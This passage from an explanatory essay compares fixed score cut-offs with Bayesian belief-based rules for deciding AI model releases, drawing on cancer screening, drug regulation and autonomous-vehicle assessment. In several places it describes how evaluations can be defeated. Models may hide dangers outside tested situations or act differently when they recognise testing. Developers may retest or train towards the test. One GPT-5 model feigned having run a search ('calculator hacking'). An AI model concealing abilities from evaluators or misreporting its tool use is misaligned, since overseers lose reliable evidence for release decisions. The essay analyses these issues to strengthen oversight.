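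Long then tested whether this extra information improved decisions. A Bayesian model using repeated snapshots made the correct yes-or-no decision about timing in 219 of 225 synthetic cases (97 per cent). In a separate analysis of 374 cases, it traced the frontier's path with substantially less error. But in the full matched comparison, a model using only the final snapshot did equally well on the yes-or-no decision.

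This tie is an example of a gain of zero, because the earlier snapshots contained information about timing but did not improve the decision. They might have improved it if the decision had depended on the exact date, for example if a developer had to choose when to schedule its next evaluation. Even then, the developer would need to know how uncertain the date was, and Long reports that the model's intervals for the date missed the true value too often.

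The approach did worse on real leaderboards. Long tested it on archives of LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two public rankings of language models, and the proposed model failed to predict them. It also failed to recover the truth in some synthetic tests. In a third study, *Frontier Inference Under Repeated Partial Reporting*, a model of the whole trajectory estimated the latest gap to the ceiling better than simpler models did across 25 synthetic trajectories, but it recovered the full path poorly. The argument that a final snapshot can hide timing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that anyone can recover the timing from real records.

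### Lessons from breast-cancer screening

Doctors make repeated decisions from noisy tests while a disease may be developing, and they have studied rules for these decisions for much longer than AI developers have. A mammogram can miss a cancer, raise a false alarm, or detect a cancer that would never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis.

Most breast screening programmes invite all women in an age range at the same interval. *Cost-Effectiveness and Harm-Benefit Analyses of Risk-Based Screening Strategies for Breast Cancer* used probabilistic models to compare this approach with schedules based on risk. The uniform programme screened women aged 50 to 69 every two years. One risk-based schedule covered women aged 50 to 74 and screened them every five years if their risk was low or medium-low, every three years if it was medium-high and every year if it was high. It averted the same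 number of deaths as the uniform programme, at much lower cost and with fewer false alarms and overdiagnoses.

The schedules depended on a woman's risk group and not on her earlier mammograms, so the gain came from using different priors for different groups. An AI developer could similarly set a stricter deployment cut-off for models it has more reason to suspect before testing.

The gain from tailoring can also be tiny. The review *Simulation modeling for stratified breast cancer screening* includes an American model that set the screening interval by age and breast density. Compared with screening every two years from age 50 to 79, the tailored schedule improved health by only 0.03 per cent and raised costs by 20.8 per cent, or $730 per woman. That came to $151,560 for each additional year of life in full health, and each woman gained the equivalent of less than two healthy days on average.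 But the tailored schedule also started screening at 40, so the figures combine the effect of tailoring with that of ten more years of screening. Yu's robotics experiment has a similar problem, because its sequential rules used several times as many attempts as the simple gate. A fair comparison of two release rules would allow both the same number of tests.

Another review, *Operational research techniques applied throughout cancer care services*, describes two studies of decisions after an abnormal mammogram. The researchers estimated each patient's probability of cancer from her mammogram and personal details, then calculated when a biopsy was worthwhile. The best cut-off on that probability depended on the patient's age. When the researchers added a follow-up mammogram as a third option, their model recommended fewer biopsies and fewer follow-up mammograms than radiologists had. The comparison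 is with expert judgement, which is closer than a fixed cut-off to how AI companies decide at present. But it does not show that patients would have been better off, because the researchers used the model itself as the standard for judging the recommendations.

*Risk‐based breast cancer follow‐up stratified by age* provides the closest medical parallel to a belief-based release rule. It uses Netherlands Cancer Registry data to build a POMDP for women who have already been treated for breast cancer. Every six months for five years, the rule determines whether to test a woman for recurrence, based on her risk factors and all her earlier test results. The model assumes that biopsies are always accurate. AI evaluators have no error-free test, so an error in a developer's belief can last much longer.

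Medical researchers can also test a screening rule on patients. *WISDOM randomized trial comparing risk-based versus annual breast cancer screening* describes the design of a trial that randomly assigns women to annual screening or to a schedule based on their risk. Random assignment lets researchers compare the two groups' outcomes without relying on a model of the disease.

### The missing comparison

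No published study appears to compare belief-based rules with cut-offs on real decisions to release AI models. The closest research on AI evaluation makes other comparisons. *Knowing When to Stop*, for example, compares fixed testing budgets with a method that keeps sampling the items whose results are still uncertain. That method can reduce the testing needed or make a score more precise, but the developer still has to decide whether the score justifies releasing the model.

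Past release decisions would be a poor basis for a comparison, because nobody knows which ones were right. Outsiders cannot see whether a model that a developer held back would have been harmless, and the danger from a released model may go unnoticed for a long time or never lead to harm. Frontier developers have also made few such decisions, and they changed their tests and thresholds from one decision to the next.

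A developer could run a more informative experiment with models whose abilities it already knows. It could train some copies of a model to have a harmless ability that stands in for a dangerous one, and leave others without it. It could then apply mitigations, run the same suite several times and apply both rules to the same records. For a fair comparison, it would have to choose the gate's cut-off and estimate the belief-based rule's probabilities on a separate set of models. The experiment would measure the actual error rates of both rules, although mitigations might work differently on an ability added for the experiment than on one acquired in ordinary training.

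## When is a fixed cut-off still the better rule?

Until someone runs such an experiment, a developer that uses a belief-based rule has to estimate the probabilities itself, and it usually stands to profit from the release. A fixed cut-off leaves it less to estimate, and the developer can publish the cut-off before testing so that anyone who sees the score can tell whether it followed the rule. If managers want to release a model that scored 16 against a cut-off of 14, they must break the rule or change it in public. Under a belief-based rule, they could justify the release by raising their estimate of how well a mitigation works.

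### A limit that outsiders can check

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that a good threshold should be clear, evidence-based and practical to apply. They also want thresholds to be quantitative, so that people know when a model is getting close to one.

A published standard also affects which products companies submit. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) studies a regulator that knows nothing about a drug in advance and a company that knows whether it works. In its example, a trial costs $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If approval brings in $100 million, a company would lose $5 million on average by testing an ineffective drug, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval brings in $1 billion, the company would gain $40 million on average. If companies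 then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and an effective drug had an 80 per cent chance of passing, 56 per cent of approved drugs would not work. Cutting the pass rate for ineffective drugs to 0.5 per cent would make testing them unprofitable, and the regulator can work this out without a prior probability that a drug works.

In the running example, a developer that knew its model was dangerous would profit from taking the test if release were worth more than about 12 times the cost of an attempt. Lowering the cut-off from 14 to 11 would raise that figure to about 80. Running an evaluation suite is cheap compared with the revenue from a leading model, so a regulator would probably have to add a fee or a penalty to deter such attempts. The theory also assumes that companies know whether their product is dangerous, which AI developers often don't.

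Cut-offs are open to commercial pressure too. A company can redefine a threshold once its models reach it, as Anthropic did for novel weapons. It can also rerun the suite until a model passes, or train the model towards the test. Outsiders can see when a published threshold changes, but they may not notice retesting or training towards the test unless the company reports every run and lets someone else write new tasks.

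Even an honest score is hard to check if the developer withholds the test. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, note that to check a claim that a model refuses 94 per cent of harmful prompts, an outsider would need the prompts, the grading method and the exact model version. Companies typically publish scores and summaries, but not enough for anyone to repeat the evaluation. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, and outside bodies ran their own evaluations, but outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims.

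Cut-offs that would each work alone can also fail when combined. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) consider a regulator that sees only a service's outputs and wants to set fees and licences that attract every compliant provider and deter all others. They prove that this is possible only if every random mixture of non-compliant services is also non-compliant.

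Suppose the limit is a 15 per cent success rate on both a cyber suite and a biology suite. One model solves 20 per cent of the cyber tasks and 5 per cent of the biology tasks, and another does the reverse, so each exceeds the limit on one suite. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random has a success rate of 12.5 per cent on both suites and passes, although users can still reach both models. If the regulator bans such averages, it also excludes a provider whose single model solves 12.5 per cent of each suite.

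### How one assumption decides the result

A belief-based rule depends heavily on its inputs. For the model that scored 16 before a mitigation and 14 after it, the probability that it is dangerous is 59 per cent if such mitigations work 10 per cent of the time, 29 per cent if they work half the time and 5 per cent if they work 90 per cent of the time. The rule permits deployment only if such mitigations are assumed to work at least 83 per cent of the time, so whoever chooses that assumption determines the decision, even if everyone agrees on both scores.

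A developer would struggle to prove such a high rate from experience. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its mitigations work at least 83 per cent of the time, it would need 16 earlier cases without a failure, and would have to verify in each that the ability was gone.

The decision also depends on the prior and the losses. If the prior probability that a model is dangerous were one in ten instead of one in two, a mitigation that works 51 per cent of the time would be enough. With a prior of one in two and a mitigation that works half the time, the developer should deploy only if a false pass is no more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false block.

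The table gives the expected loss when the assumed success rate may be wrong. It covers models that scored 16, went through a mitigation and then took one more test. For these models, the belief-based rule amounts to a cut-off on the second score, and that cut-off depends on how well the developer thinks the mitigation works.

| Rule for the second score | Mitigation really works 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
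|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: deploy at 11 or less | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Belief-based, assuming 10%: 10 or less | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Belief-based, assuming 50%: 12 or less | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Belief-based, assuming 90%: 14 or less | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The belief-based rule does best when the developer's assumption is right. But if the developer assumes 90 per cent and the true figure is 10 per cent, the rule's expected loss is more than three times that of the fixed cut-off. Never deploying any of these models would be better, with an expected loss of 0.31. A fixed cut-off is therefore the better rule when a developer is likely to overrate its mitigations and nobody can correct it.

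This advantage depends on a well-chosen cut-off. The original gate, with its cut-off at 14, does exactly as badly as the rule that uses the most optimistic belief. The rule that assumes a moderate 50 per cent is about as robust as the better gate, since its expected loss never exceeds 0.24. The table gives more reason to avoid optimistic beliefs than to avoid using the record.

### Who should set the probabilities and the costs?

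The developer knows most about its mitigations, but it gains from a release, while other people would bear much of the harm from a false pass. So the developer could propose the probabilities and provide evidence for them, and a public body could decide how much worse a false pass is than a false block.

Drug regulation offers a precedent for overseeing priors. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on trials that combine new results with earlier data. According to *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, companies must justify how they use the earlier data and show that it will not bias the results. The FDA's summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), also covers a trial's operating characteristics, such as how often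 its design would lead to a wrong conclusion. Under a similar requirement, a developer that assumed a 90 per cent success rate for the mitigation would have to disclose that its rule passes 8 per cent of the models on which the mitigation failed, or 2.5 per cent if it assumed a 50 per cent success rate.

The harm from a false block is also disputed, because delaying release may itself reduce safety. The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* argues, tentatively, that companies should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. A company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so a model with harmful goals could shape its successors before the public sees it. A wide gap between internal and public models also gives society less time to adapt and concentrates power in the companies that have the best models.

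The post accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also accepts that public release could speed up AI research elsewhere, which it calls plausibly the biggest downside. Its author still guesses that the benefits of release outweigh the harms on most people's values, but gives no estimate that a developer could use in a decision rule.

In the running example, the developer should deploy the model with a 29 per cent probability of danger if the loss from a false block is slightly more than four times the assumed figure. The decision also depends on internal use. If a dangerous model already causes a loss of 5 inside the company, and public release would bring the total to 10, release adds only 5, which raises the limit on the probability of danger from about 9 to about 17 per cent. It would be perverse to release a model more readily because it is already doing harm,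 so the developer should apply its rule before internal use as well. A gate does not avoid disputes about these losses, because the right cut-off depends on them too.

### What no rule can learn from the scores

Neither a fixed cut-off nor a sequential rule can detect some dangers from evaluation results alone. Liu, in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, considers an auditor who sees only how a model behaves in evaluations. Suppose an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one in every situation the evaluation can reach, and fails only in situations that arise after release. Every test result is then equally likely from both models, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the odds that the model is safe never change, however many results the auditor collects.

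Suppose that 5 per cent of models in the running example are dangerous only in situations outside the suite and otherwise score like acceptable ones. Half of the rest are openly dangerous and half are acceptable. Even if unlimited testing ruled out open danger, a model would still have a 9.5 per cent probability of hidden danger. This is just above the limit, so the developer should hold every model. If the share of hidden dangers were 4 per cent, the probability would be 7.7 per cent and the developer could deploy models with good enough records. The developer cannot tell from scores on the suite which share is right.

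The untested situation may be ordinary. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then deployed in a snowy region. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

If the evaluators reach the dangerous situation occasionally, more testing helps, but slowly. Liu shows that the number of trials needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the chance of reaching the situation in one trial. By Srivastava's formula, evaluators need about 3/ε independent trials for a 95 per cent chance of reaching it at least once, or about 30,000 trials if it comes up once in 10,000.

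A developer therefore needs what Liu calls a bridge assumption, a reason to think that behaviour in the tests carries over to deployment. The developer can extend the tests to the missing situations, restrict how the model's behaviour can vary in those situations, or find trustworthy evidence other than behaviour. Each of these also needs to be justified. For instance, Srivastava analyses probes that read a model's internal state, but their usefulness depends on how accurately they detect the hidden condition.

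Liu's result shows that models could hide dangers in this way, but not how often real models do. Behavioural tests are still useful for finding faults and estimating risk in situations like those tested. They can support a wider claim about deployment only when combined with a bridge assumption.

### Registering assumptions and letting others assess them

A developer can at least commit to its assumptions before it sees the scores. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) proposes a "normative pre-analysis plan", in which researchers choose their estimation method and decision rule before collecting data. For a release decision, the plan would include the prior, the losses, the success rate of each mitigation and the maximum number of runs. A developer that had registered a success rate of 50 per cent could not raise it to 90 per cent after seeing a score of 14.

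The plan must also specify when the evidence expires. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a certificate for AI systems that consists of a lower bound on reliability, the assumptions behind it, and its scope, including the model version and the mix of tasks. The certificate does not carry over to an upgraded model. By that standard, every mitigation would require a new certificate, but a developer that registered a transition step could still use the old scores as evidence.

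Registration does not stop a developer from writing down 90 per cent at the start, so someone else needs to examine the figure. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors publish their evidence where that is safe, and otherwise show it to independent reviewers in confidence. Authors who can do neither would not be allowed to use the evidence to claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release. Reviewers could overrule authors who asked for more secrecy than they needed. The proposal is for papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, but a regulator could apply the same conditions to a developer's claims about its mitigations.

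### Worst-case priors

Independent assessors may still disagree about the right figure. Engineers who assess self-driving cars address this with conservative Bayesian inference. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses this method because, when a car has had few or no failures, the conclusions are "seriously sensitive" to assumptions in the prior that nobody can justify. Assessors state only what they can support. They then update every prior that fits those statements and use the worst result, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains.

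Suppose the assessors can agree only that the mitigation works between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. After scores of 16 and 14, the probability of danger lies between 13 and 47 per cent. They use 47 per cent and hold the model back. To be deployed, it would have needed a second score of 11 or less. The developer can improve its chances of deployment by providing evidence that narrows the range.

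*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that no single prior is the worst case for every question, and that using the wrong one makes the results too optimistic. For example, suppose eight of ten models are acceptable after a mitigation that never does harm. Assuming all ten were dangerous beforehand is pessimistic about the models, but it implies that the mitigation worked on eight out of ten. If only five were dangerous, it worked on three out of five. A developer that used the first assumption to estimate the success rate would be too confident in its next mitigation.

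Assessors who reason from the worst case also need to limit how much hidden danger they assume exists outside the tests. Without a limit, the worst case will always be bad enough to block a release.

### A hard limit combined with a belief

A developer can combine a fixed cut-off with an estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous, and deploy the model only if it meets both conditions. Suppose the latest score must be 11 or less and the probability of danger must be below about 9 per cent. An unchanged model that scored 20 and then 10 would meet the cut-off, but its probability of danger would be too high. The model that scored 16 and then 14 would fail the cut-off, even if the developer assumes that its mitigation works 90 per cent of the time. Whatever the developer assumes, a dangerous model has at most a 1.3 per cent chance of passing on any one run, provided that nobody has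 fitted the model to the test.

However, the combined rule produces more false blocks. It blocks an unchanged model that scored 8 and then 12, even though that model has less than a 0.1 per cent probability of being dangerous.

Jackson and colleagues suggest a different combination, in which the threshold applies to a risk estimate from a Bayesian network, a model that links many uncertain quantities and updates them as evidence arrives. The network can include evidence that a test score leaves out, such as how attackers behave, but the threshold is only as trustworthy as the network's inputs.

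An e-process can support a combined rule that needs no prior. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the work of Bates and colleagues to tests that continue over time. The regulator announces an entry cost and a reward for reaching each level of evidence, and the company may stop testing whenever it likes.

In the running example, a developer might earn restricted access at a level of 20 and full release at 100. By Ville's inequality, at most 5 per cent of dangerous models would ever reach the first level, and at most 1 per cent the second. An acceptable model would need a little over 80 tasks on average to reach the first and a little over 125 to reach the second. If restricted access is worth $100 million and full release another $900 million, the average reward for a dangerous model is at most

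$100 million / 20 + $900 million / 100 = $14 million

so an entry cost of $14 million would remove the incentive to bluff. After a mitigation, the developer would have to start again, and the public would face a new risk of up to 5 per cent.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a staged version of this idea for self-driving cars, in which each stage of deployment depends on a conservative estimate of future safety. The estimate improves as the cars drive without failures. Assessors can count driving from before a software change only if they assume the change was an improvement. An AI developer makes a similar assumption when it estimates how often a mitigation works.

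### Checking forecasts after release

A developer's beliefs deserve more trust if its earlier forecasts proved accurate. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make such forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving users about tool use. After release, they applied the same graders to real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

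When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts also covered 13 of these cases. The simulations were right in 12 of them and the existing test in seven. Three of the existing test's six misses were on extremism, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. When smaller changes were included, the simulations were right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16.

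The predicted rates were less accurate, though most were within a factor of five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would predict rates more accurately than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The results for GPT-5.4 did not support this (p = 0.66), partly because many rates had hardly changed.

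The study also shows that registering forecasts and disclosing later changes lets readers see how much each revision mattered. The researchers registered their first set of forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set after release but before looking at the outcomes. They later found two errors in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had favoured the simulation. Correcting them raised the p-value for the simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts from 0.006 to 0.047, and the researchers say this result should not count as confirmatory.

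Outside assessors could run a weaker version of the method. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

These forecasts concern everyday misbehaviour, so even accurate ones would not show that a developer can judge rare catastrophic risks. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Like any record of past releases, the forecasts also provide little evidence about how often developers block models that are safe to release.

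The developer can test the assumption that decides the running example without waiting for a release. Before each retraining check, it can record the probability that the mitigation has removed the ability, and then compare its forecasts with the results. If it forecast 90 per cent ten times and the ability came back in five of those cases, assessors would have good reason to reject the figure, because if 90 per cent were right, the ability would come back five or more times in only about one in 600 sets of ten checks.
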